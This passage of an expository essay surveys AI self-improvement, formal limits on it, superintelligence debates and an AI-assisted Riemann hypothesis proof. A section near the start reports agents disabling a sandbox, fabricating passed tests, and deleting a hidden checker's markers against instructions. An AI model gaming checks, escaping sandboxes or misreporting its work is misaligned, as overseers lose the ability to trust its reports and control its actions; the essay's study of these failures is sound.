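A system can also help its successors without editing its own code. AlphaEvolve, which found faster ways to multiply matrices, searches for better programs of any kind its users specify. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best correct programs go into a database as starting points for later proposals. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve can develop separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short and best long programs.

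*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports two results from Google's use of AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster on average. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes, so it reduced the time needed to train its own successors.

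A faster routine saves time only on its own part of the training. If that part took a twentieth of the training time, making it 23 percent faster would shorten training by about 1 percent. To make the next model cheaper still, AlphaEvolve would have to find another speedup. Cheaper training also doesn't make the next model reason better unless Google spends the savings on more training or more experiments.

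### Exploiting a fixed test

Google wanted to do the same work in less computing time, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator measured that directly. Many tests only approximate what their designers want, and a system that tries thousands of changes will probably find some that raise the score without achieving the designers' goal.

The Self-Taught Optimizer once reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent because a program had returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. The scorer accepted the array and divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test examples. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on calls to the language model, programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected them.

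A search of 10,000 GPT-4 rewrites found that 0.42 percent appeared to remove the sandbox, a restriction on what the code could do while running. Adding a warning didn't reduce the rate. Comments in the code typically described the removal as a way to make the program more efficient.

In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all had passed, when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve an agent without this fault. Their code marked each real use of a tool, and a hidden checker treated any marker in the model's own text as evidence that it had made up the result. One line of agents scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the fabrication. After two modifications, another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent test results, but the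 checker could no longer detect them.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checker because agents exploited it more often when they could see it. But hiding it didn't solve the problem, since a change that happens to disable the checker gets a high score whether or not the agent knows why.

### Training a 30-billion-parameter model without people

A system that modifies only the code around a model leaves the weights, the largest part of an AI system, unchanged. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to post-training, which changes the weights. The system ran for several weeks on a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, with the goal of solving logic puzzles in a public competition run by Nvidia, the model's developer.

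People prepared and checked a standard training setup, and the system then went through four rounds without them:

1. Eight identical agents received copies of the setup. One trained the model unchanged, to measure how much results varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change.
2. The agents edited the training code and data, ran the training, fixed errors and tested the resulting models.
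3. Another agent summarised the results and looked up the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A final agent rewrote the search plan for the next round, following rules that it could not change.

Every round started from the original setup, so only the plan and a record of findings carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried giving agents specialised roles and having them build on each other's unfinished work, like a human research team. This failed, partly because the effects of each change became mixed up with those of earlier ones.

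The trained model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 on June 1, 2026. The system also completed runs on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human entries of that size for comparison.

Other agents have done much worse at post-training. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports tests in which agents trained four small models. The trained models averaged between 0 and 3.3 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, depending on the agent. The untrained versions averaged 1.7 percent, and the versions trained by their developers averaged 29.2 percent. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later system, beat earlier agents at training four small models and brought one model close to its developer's version at writing code. A-Evolve-Training had a carefully prepared setup, weeks of computing and a single type of puzzle to learn, so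 its result may not carry over to post-training in general.

Its most interesting result is that later gains in the system's internal development score did not raise its leaderboard score. The system used the development score to compare training methods between submissions. In the later rounds, some methods raised it to a record 0.93 or 0.94, mostly by improving accuracy on equation puzzles, where the model had been weakest, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. But the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system concluded that the development score had become misleading and began looking for changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score, such as reducing the share of overrepresented puzzles in the training data.

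Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than mere optimisation, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly right, since nobody told it that the equation puzzles were the problem or how to respond. But it detected that one measure had failed because people had given it a second one, along with fixed rules to prioritise the leaderboard and watch for gaps between the two scores.

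## What logic, information theory and computation rule out

The failures described so far came from particular tests and programs, and better engineering might prevent them. Some writers argue that theorems set limits on self-improvement that no engineering can remove. The theorems are correct, but each depends on assumptions that real systems often break, for example that a program receives nothing from outside or must handle every possible problem.

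### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Suppose a program changes itself only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile, as the Gödel machine does. Some changes, such as switching from repeated addition to long multiplication, pose no problem, but creating a successor that also makes decisions by searching for proofs does. The program can't work out all the successor's decisions in advance, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be good: the successor will act only on what it has proved, and whatever it proves is true.

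The program can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true, at least if both use the same axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved something more general. Let T be such a system, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Then

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

So T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. Gödel's result is the case where φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1.

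In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for self-modifying programs that became known as the Löbian obstacle. Such a program can't prove that a successor with the same axioms reasons soundly. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the program can't prove this about its current reasoning either, so keeping the old code takes as much unproved trust as switching to the successor.

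If T includes an axiom stating that T's own theorems are true, T is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that a terrible change is an improvement. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an example called the procrastination paradox. A program's only goal is that a button gets pressed at some point. It concludes that waiting does no harm, because its successor will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Every successor concludes the same thing, so the button is never pressed. A program using standard set theory can't rely on its successor's proofs, so it presses the button. Any way round the Löbian obstacle has to avoid this paradox.

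There are several partial solutions:

- **Weaker successors.** Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later system add the axiom that the theorems of the one before are true. A program using T₇ can trust a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another in this way.
- **Restricted statements.** In one infinite sequence of systems, each can prove that the next is right about statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each time separately. "The program never destroys the world" might be one. This allows any number of rewrites, but the program has to express its reasons in that form.
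- **Different logics.** Löb's theorem depends on specific rules about what a reasoner knows about its own knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have these rules, and offers two that avoid the problem.
- **Probabilities.** Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoners who use probabilities instead of proofs.

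Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Armstrong's point. They sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's rewards depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. One proof also assumes that the agent's choices fit together well, which Demski and colleagues find unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The proofs concern whether a design would remain stable, but a self-improver also needs reasons to change. Using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty. According to Fallenstein and Soares, one probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle ran into the procrastination paradox.

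Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid the obstacle by testing a new version instead of proving anything about it, but they lose the guarantee that a proof would provide. A program that fails 0.3 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests in a row. Tests also reveal little about situations unlike the ones tested.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any proof about the outside world starts from assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Proof is more useful for narrow facts about code. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs attach proofs to their modifications so that people can still establish properties of the whole system. Such a program might prove that its next version can't delete the logs, and use tests to find out whether that version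 writes better code.

### Judging every possible update

A self-modifying system needs a verifier, whether based on proofs or tests, to accept or reject each proposed update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a verifier sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. They prove that no program that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for all possible updates.

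Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0. Someone proposes a new version that works like this:

1. Run the verifier on this same update.
2. If the verifier accepts it, output 0. If the verifier rejects it, output 1.

If the verifier accepts the update, the new version scores 0 and is no improvement. If it rejects the update, the new version would have scored 1, so the verifier is wrong either way. Such a program is possible because Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

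Moser and colleagues also show that no verifier that makes random choices can be right at least two thirds of the time on every update, because a deterministic program could then calculate its probabilities and choose the more likely answer. Keeping the verifier's code secret makes an update it fails on harder to find, but such an update still exists. The theorem doesn't cover verifiers that consult people.

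Their result is closely related to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. Both results still allow proofs about particular programs. A verifier can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. A more useful verifier requires proofs, as the Gödel machine does. If its axioms are true, it will accept only real improvements, but it will miss infinitely many of them. It misses some because a program can list everything that has a proof, but no program can list every real improvement. Some improvements depend on the old version never outputting 1, however long it ran, which is why no such list is possible.

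Practical systems limit the number of candidates and how long each may run. The verifier can then run every candidate and judge each one correctly by its score within the time limit. The troublesome update no longer works, because a candidate that runs the whole verifier inside itself exceeds the time limit and scores zero.

But a time limit can hide losses. Suppose the current version solves all ten test tasks, but always just after the limit, so it scores zero. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth. It scores one, so the verifier accepts it. After five such updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its score has risen from zero to five even though it can solve only half as many tasks as before. Retesting occasionally with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

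Lu's program-repair experiment concerns a different limit, which is set by the rules a system works under. The program could reach 2,187 targets under looser rules about which parts of the code it could edit, but only 81 under stricter ones. Counterexamples only made the search faster. Lu proves that, if the old and new verifiers accept only correct solutions, a new version can solve a task beyond the old system's limits only if it uses something the old rules excluded or the new verifier accepts something the old one would have rejected. This result is nearly true by definition, but it suggests that it is useful to ask which rule changed when someone claims a breakthrough.

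### What a closed program can produce

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

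If a deterministic program P runs for t steps with no input, its output x satisfies

K(x) ≤ K(P) + K(t) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on P or t. The reason is that "run P for t steps" already describes x completely. The number of steps takes little space to describe, so even a trillion steps add only about 50 bits. Since a program's successors are among its outputs, the same bound applies to them. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, cites a similar result by Matt Mahoney, that the complexity of the *n*th version grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

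That is right about facts that the program's code doesn't imply. A closed program can't work out the height of a mountain it has no data about, however long it runs. But complexity doesn't measure skill, since the results of a million coin tosses are complex and useless. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, although this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

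AlphaZero is a practical example. Its network has millions of weights, but computers usually generate "random" numbers from a formula. If AlphaZero's were generated this way, the trained network's complexity is at most that of the training program, the formula's starting number and the number of steps, plus a constant. Training made the network superhuman without adding much complexity in this sense. However, the bound allows unlimited computation, and much of the skill in chess lies in finding good moves without it. With true random numbers, like Ashby's, the bound would no longer hold, but they help only if something selects among the results.

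Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but he confuses what a program can do now with what it could eventually do. He supposes that a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. He argues that because the rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But a child who can't multiply today may learn to by next year, and that doesn't mean she can already multiply.

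In the 1940s, John von Neumann discussed machines that build other machines in terms closer to the ordinary idea of ability. Zhang and colleagues quote his description of "complication" as "the potentiality to do things". He thought that machines below some critical size could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build others with more potential than themselves. He never defined complication precisely, so this is a conjecture about ability and doesn't contradict the bound on description length.

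### What a powerful predictor must contain

A related theorem does connect complexity to ability. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers programs that see a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that any predictor *p* that succeeds on every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* satisfies

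K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant. To see why, take any predictor and construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is hardly more complex than the predictor, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. A predictor that succeeds on everything up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* itself.

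Together with the bound on closed programs, this means that a program with no input can't turn itself into a general predictor of sequences much more complex than its own code. But the theorem only rules out success on every such sequence, so a simple program can still succeed on some of them. For example, a program that always predicts 0 eventually succeeds on a million random digits followed by endless 0s, though that sequence is far more complex than the program.

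Legg also proves that one simple predictor succeeds on every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough *n*. This predictor runs all the short programs for a while and follows one that has matched the digits so far. Sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore impossible to compute in practice, and a real system is unlikely to meet them. The simple predictor is itself far too slow to use.

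Another of Legg's theorems shows that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold. For any level of complexity above the threshold, nobody can prove within the system that a predictor succeeds on everything up to that level, even when it does. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

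### Information and self-training

Training a language model on its own output raises a question about information as well as complexity. Suppose X is a fact about the world, Y is evidence about it, and someone works out Z from Y alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. For example, suppose a witness reports the result of a coin toss and is right 60 percent of the time. Her report carries about 0.03 bits of information about the result. Rewriting, summarising or thinking about the report can't increase this, but asking more witnesses can.

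In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use this inequality and some simple models to argue that closed self-training is not self-improvement. If a new model trains only to reproduce the old model's outputs, and has unlimited samples, the best it can do is to become an exact copy. With limited samples, it also loses variety. Let diversity be the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, then

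expected diversity of the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × current diversity

With samples of 1,000, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains on average after 1,000 generations, and less than 1 percent after 5,000. This is an idealised version of model collapse. Zenil and colleagues present it as a result about random copying, and neural networks can behave differently.

Even a small share of outside data can prevent the drift if its total influence over time is large enough. In another of their models, each generation mixes the current distribution with a correct one from outside. If outside data makes up half of the first mixture, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only about 1 percent of the original error remains after 100 rounds, even though the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on,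 the error never falls below half its original size.

Most successful training loops break the assumption that the model only copies itself, because something outside the model, such as the rules of Go, a proof checker or a measured running time, determines which outputs count as good. Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as real sources of improvement. Even the Gemma models that judged their own Knights and Knaves solutions did more than copy themselves, because they favoured some solutions over others.

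The data-processing inequality also allows a system to get more use out of information it already has. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a long row with one marked position. If the row has 1,024 positions, it contains 10 bits of information about where the mark is. Someone who has checked half the positions has 5.5 of those bits on average, and checking the rest provides the other 4.5 without any new data. Likewise, the rules of chess imply which moves are best, but working that out takes computation.

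The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the claim in the paper's subtitle that self-improvement is not near "without symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues define such synthesis as building and testing explicit models, such as programs, equations or formal rules, and they allow a neural network to do it. A language model that writes code and runs tests already does some of this. Zenil and colleagues also describe Fable and Astra, two systems from leading developers, as no longer purely statistical language models.

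### All possible problems and the ones people have

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, concern averages over all possible problems. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. After someone sees two of the labels, two rules remain, one that labels the third object 0 and one that labels it 1. If all eight rules are equally likely, no method can guess the third label correctly more than half the time.

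Nearly all possible rules have no pattern to find, though. Of all strings of 100 binary digits, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The average in the theorem is therefore mostly an average over noise, while the problems people care about, such as translating a letter or designing a bridge, have a great deal of structure. Yampolskiy uses the theorems to argue that a search through all possible designs for minds is hopeless because nothing would narrow it down. But designers narrow the search by starting with designs that work and knowledge of why they work.

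Computational hardness is a more serious limit. Many important problems belong to a class called NP, in which proposed solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no amount of self-improvement would produce a method that solves every case of the hardest of these problems exactly in a reasonable time. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time. Yampolskiy concludes that better solutions to such problems will have to come from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

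Computational hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, so it leaves room for better algorithms to make progress on others. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, but better algorithms have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. In other cases, a better method can find a good approximation sooner. Hardness also limits people, so it is no reason to think machines can't surpass them.

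In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies programs with unlimited time and memory. Lu proves that a program that revises itself by computable steps can only settle yes-or-no questions that some program could settle with the same resources, even if it rewrites the part that makes the improvements. A finite collection of training data doesn't change this, because some program could have contained the data from the start. Self-revision therefore can't produce a program that can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. But the questions within reach include every one that an ordinary computer could ever settle, and the theorem doesn't limit practical gains or how fast they come.

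Lu also considers when a learner can safely dismiss its teacher. Suppose a teacher labels whole numbers by a secret rule, which adds up some of the last three binary digits and reports whether the total is odd. If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, the third answer follows from the first two, so two rules still fit. If it asks about 1, 2 and 4, it can work out the answer for every whole number and no longer needs the teacher. This works only if the learner knows what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out from arbitrary code which questions would be enough, so a learner can pass many tests without being able to show that its learning is complete.

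### Yampolskiy's other limits and convergence theory

Some of the obstacles on Yampolskiy's list are physical. The speed of light, quantum noise and energy limit how much any computer can do, though he accepts that present machines are nowhere near these limits. Some tasks also have a maximum level of performance, which checkers programs have already reached by playing perfectly. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a longer version of Yampolskiy's argument, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. It might become 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, and soon find no further improvements.

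Other obstacles arise in judging whether a new version is better. If one version of a program is better at chess and another at poker, neither is better overall until somebody decides how much each game matters. Testing for abilities beyond the tester's own is also difficult. Small bugs, each too minor to attract attention, may pile up over many versions until the system can no longer judge its successors correctly. These are practical risks, and no theorem shows that they must stop every system from improving itself.

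Yampolskiy also suggests that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. The argument is that a complete self-model would take up all the system's memory, leaving none to record the result, and the system would have to model any memory it added. But Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that recovers its own code and simulates it. They point out that a system's description of itself need not be an uncompressed copy, though they find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves. A system can make partial improvements without that access. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine gave themselves better editing tools without understanding every weight of the language model they ran on.

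In his convergence theory, Yampolskiy argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different self-improving systems will all reach it. To run faster, they will then shrink their code until they arrive at the same smallest program. This program would resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and which no computer can run exactly. Yampolskiy also expects the systems' goals to converge, because resources and survival help with almost any goal, and he thinks a single decision-maker could end up controlling everything. He says convergence could fail if, for example, intelligence has no limit, several programs are equally small, or systems are specialised for different environments.

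He calls the theory an intuition, and chess gives a reason to doubt it. The shortest program that plays perfect chess is probably one of the slowest, while fast programs store a lot of knowledge. Systems that improve their speed may therefore grow larger, and they may differ from one another depending on which problems they need to solve quickly.

The table sets out what each barrier rules out and what lifts it.

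| Barrier | What it rules out | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem | A proof that everything a successor with the same axioms proves is true | Weaker successors, restricted statements, probabilistic reasoning, or tests without a guarantee |
| Undecidability of improvement | An automatic verifier that judges every possible update correctly | Limits on time and candidates, but only for the score within those limits |
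| Complexity of closed programs | Output much more complex than the program that produced it | Outside data or random input |
| Legg's theorem | A simple predictor that succeeds on every sequence up to a high complexity | Considering only sequences that a computer can produce in a feasible time |
| Data-processing inequality | New information about the world from reprocessing old evidence | New observations |
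| Pure self-imitation | Improvement through copying alone | A checker, another way of selecting outputs, or enough outside data |
| No-free-lunch theorems | A method that is better on average over all possible problems | Problems with patterns |
| Computational hardness, if P ≠ NP | Fast exact solutions to every case of the hardest NP problems | Easier cases or approximate answers |
| Lu's computability theorem | Self-revision that settles questions no program could settle with the same resources | An outside source of answers that no such program could compute |
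| Physical limits | Unlimited computation | Nothing known |

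## How far above human reasoning a system could go, and has gone

The theorems about computation and information apply to people as well as machines, and none of them sets a limit at the human level. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch nevertheless argues that no machine could understand anything that people are in principle unable to understand, though it could think faster and remember more.

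### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch reasons by analogy with computers. A pocket calculator can do only the operations its makers built in, but a universal computer can follow any list of instructions. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run, so an old laptop could eventually calculate anything a supercomputer can. There is no known level above this. Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain things has a similar threshold and that people have crossed it, so he calls them universal explainers.

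His argument against higher minds goes roughly like this:

1. Thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. A person with enough time and paper can follow any program.
3. So a person could go through every step by which a superior mind came to understand something.
4. If the person still couldn't understand it, the obstacle would not be speed or memory. Deutsch thinks that believing in such an obstacle means believing that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

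History gives him some support. Human brains evolved among people who hunted and gathered food, yet their descendants worked out what happens inside stars.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is that a person can follow steps without understanding them. Turing worked through his chess program by hand, and someone who had never seen a chessboard could have done the same without learning anything about the game. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Deutsch can reply that people could learn the superior mind's ideas instead of merely carrying out its steps, but whether people can learn every possible idea is the question in dispute. His claim about people is a conjecture because nobody has defined an explanation as precisely as mathematicians have defined a universal computer.

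### What speed and memory can decide

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people have limited time. Fifty years of work at 2,000 hours a year comes to 100,000 hours, and some arguments take longer than that to read.

Some fairly short statements have proofs, but only ones far too long for anyone to read. This is true for any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, because no program can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof might be. If one could, another program could find out whether any statement has a proof by trying every text up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Gödel noticed in the same year that adding an axiom can make a proof far shorter, but somebody has to find the axiom and have a reason to believe it.

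The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group, and it does best on problems that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

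Deutsch's argument allows speed and collective superintelligence but denies quality superintelligence. The main evidence for quality superintelligence is the comparison with animals, since a chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would presumably still not discover calculus. Deutsch can answer that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not. Nobody can tell from existing animals whether there is another threshold further up.

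Whether a system can exceed its designer depends less on this disagreement than it seems to. A machine that did a century's work in physics every week would far surpass people at physics, even if people could eventually understand all of its results. If it did the same in every other subject, it would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and Deutsch could still be right.

### Questions that may be closed to people

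The philosopher Colin McGinn denies that people can understand everything. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may grasp properties that a rat can't, and a person may grasp properties that a monkey can't. McGinn sees no reason why another kind of mind couldn't grasp properties that people can't.

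Colin McGinn thinks people can't understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection reveals experiences but not neurons, and examining a brain reveals neurons but not experiences, so he argues that neither can supply the concept that links the two. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but people have formed concepts of many things they can't observe, such as electrons. Daniel Dennett also objected to McGinn's comparison between the limits of human and animal understanding. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons because it can't understand the question either, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness.

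If McGinn is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might answer a question that people never could, and people might be able to confirm the answer without understanding it. A milder version of this has already happened in mathematics.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Let P(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let li(x) be a standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

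|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

There are 78,498 primes up to one million. The estimate is 78,628, which is 130 too high, and the formula allows an error of up to 550. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, but nobody had proved it.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how they worked. Mathematicians had already proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

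Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding case for whole numbers. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives the example of a step that imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

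The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
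2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the steps, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Claude to run the checks, as did Andrew Sutherland of MIT (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run again, so nobody has to rely on Claude to confirm its own proof.

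### A proof that nobody yet understands

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof, which seemed to draw on the full power of several modern fields. Alpöge's outline was little help, and one expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code was a reason to take it seriously. Within two days Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them.

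Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would take 125 years. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines. Reading it at a line a minute would take about eight months on the same schedule. Understanding it would take longer, and the lines may be denser, but the main obstacle seems to have been length, as Deutsch's argument would lead one to expect. The case also supports his critics, because without a much shorter version no single person could have read the whole proof.

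Philosophers disagree about whether to call the AI's Riemann result a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share, follow and learn from a proof. This is partly a dispute about a word, since the hypothesis is true either way. But mathematicians also wanted to understand the result, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), says that "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

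### How much depended on Alpöge

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided it for months. Some evidence supports this. Claude produced only a partial result when Anthropic asked it to resolve the hypothesis earlier, and according to Quanta Magazine, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, needed its human's expertise. The earlier attempt is not a clean comparison, though, because it may have used a different model and a different amount of time. A better test would give the same model the same computing time without Alpöge.

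Mathematicians working without AI had failed for 167 years. On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on his own proof without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers had reported problems in it, found with the help of AI models.

Few people expected machines to get this far so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting 2035. These forecasts, like the flat record of human Go before 2016, are a reason to distrust confident estimates of where a limit lies.

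### Open problems with little human guidance

Other results depended less on a particular mathematician. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who noted that the model had used difficult mathematics people had produced, but thought that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

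OpenAI went much further on October 6, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of these problems, which mathematicians had left unsolved.

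About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human readers had to check the rest, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Lean code doesn't guarantee that the accompanying text is correct either. Torres describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined another OpenAI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

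A result in computer science shows more clearly where the ideas came from. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If linking A to B costs $2, B to C $3 and A to C $4, the cheapest set leaves out the link from A to C. The usual method considers the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. But the number of steps needed to sort *m* links grows like *m* × log *m*, somewhat faster than *m* itself. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that needed only a fixed number of steps per link, used the costs only by comparing them, and made no random choices.

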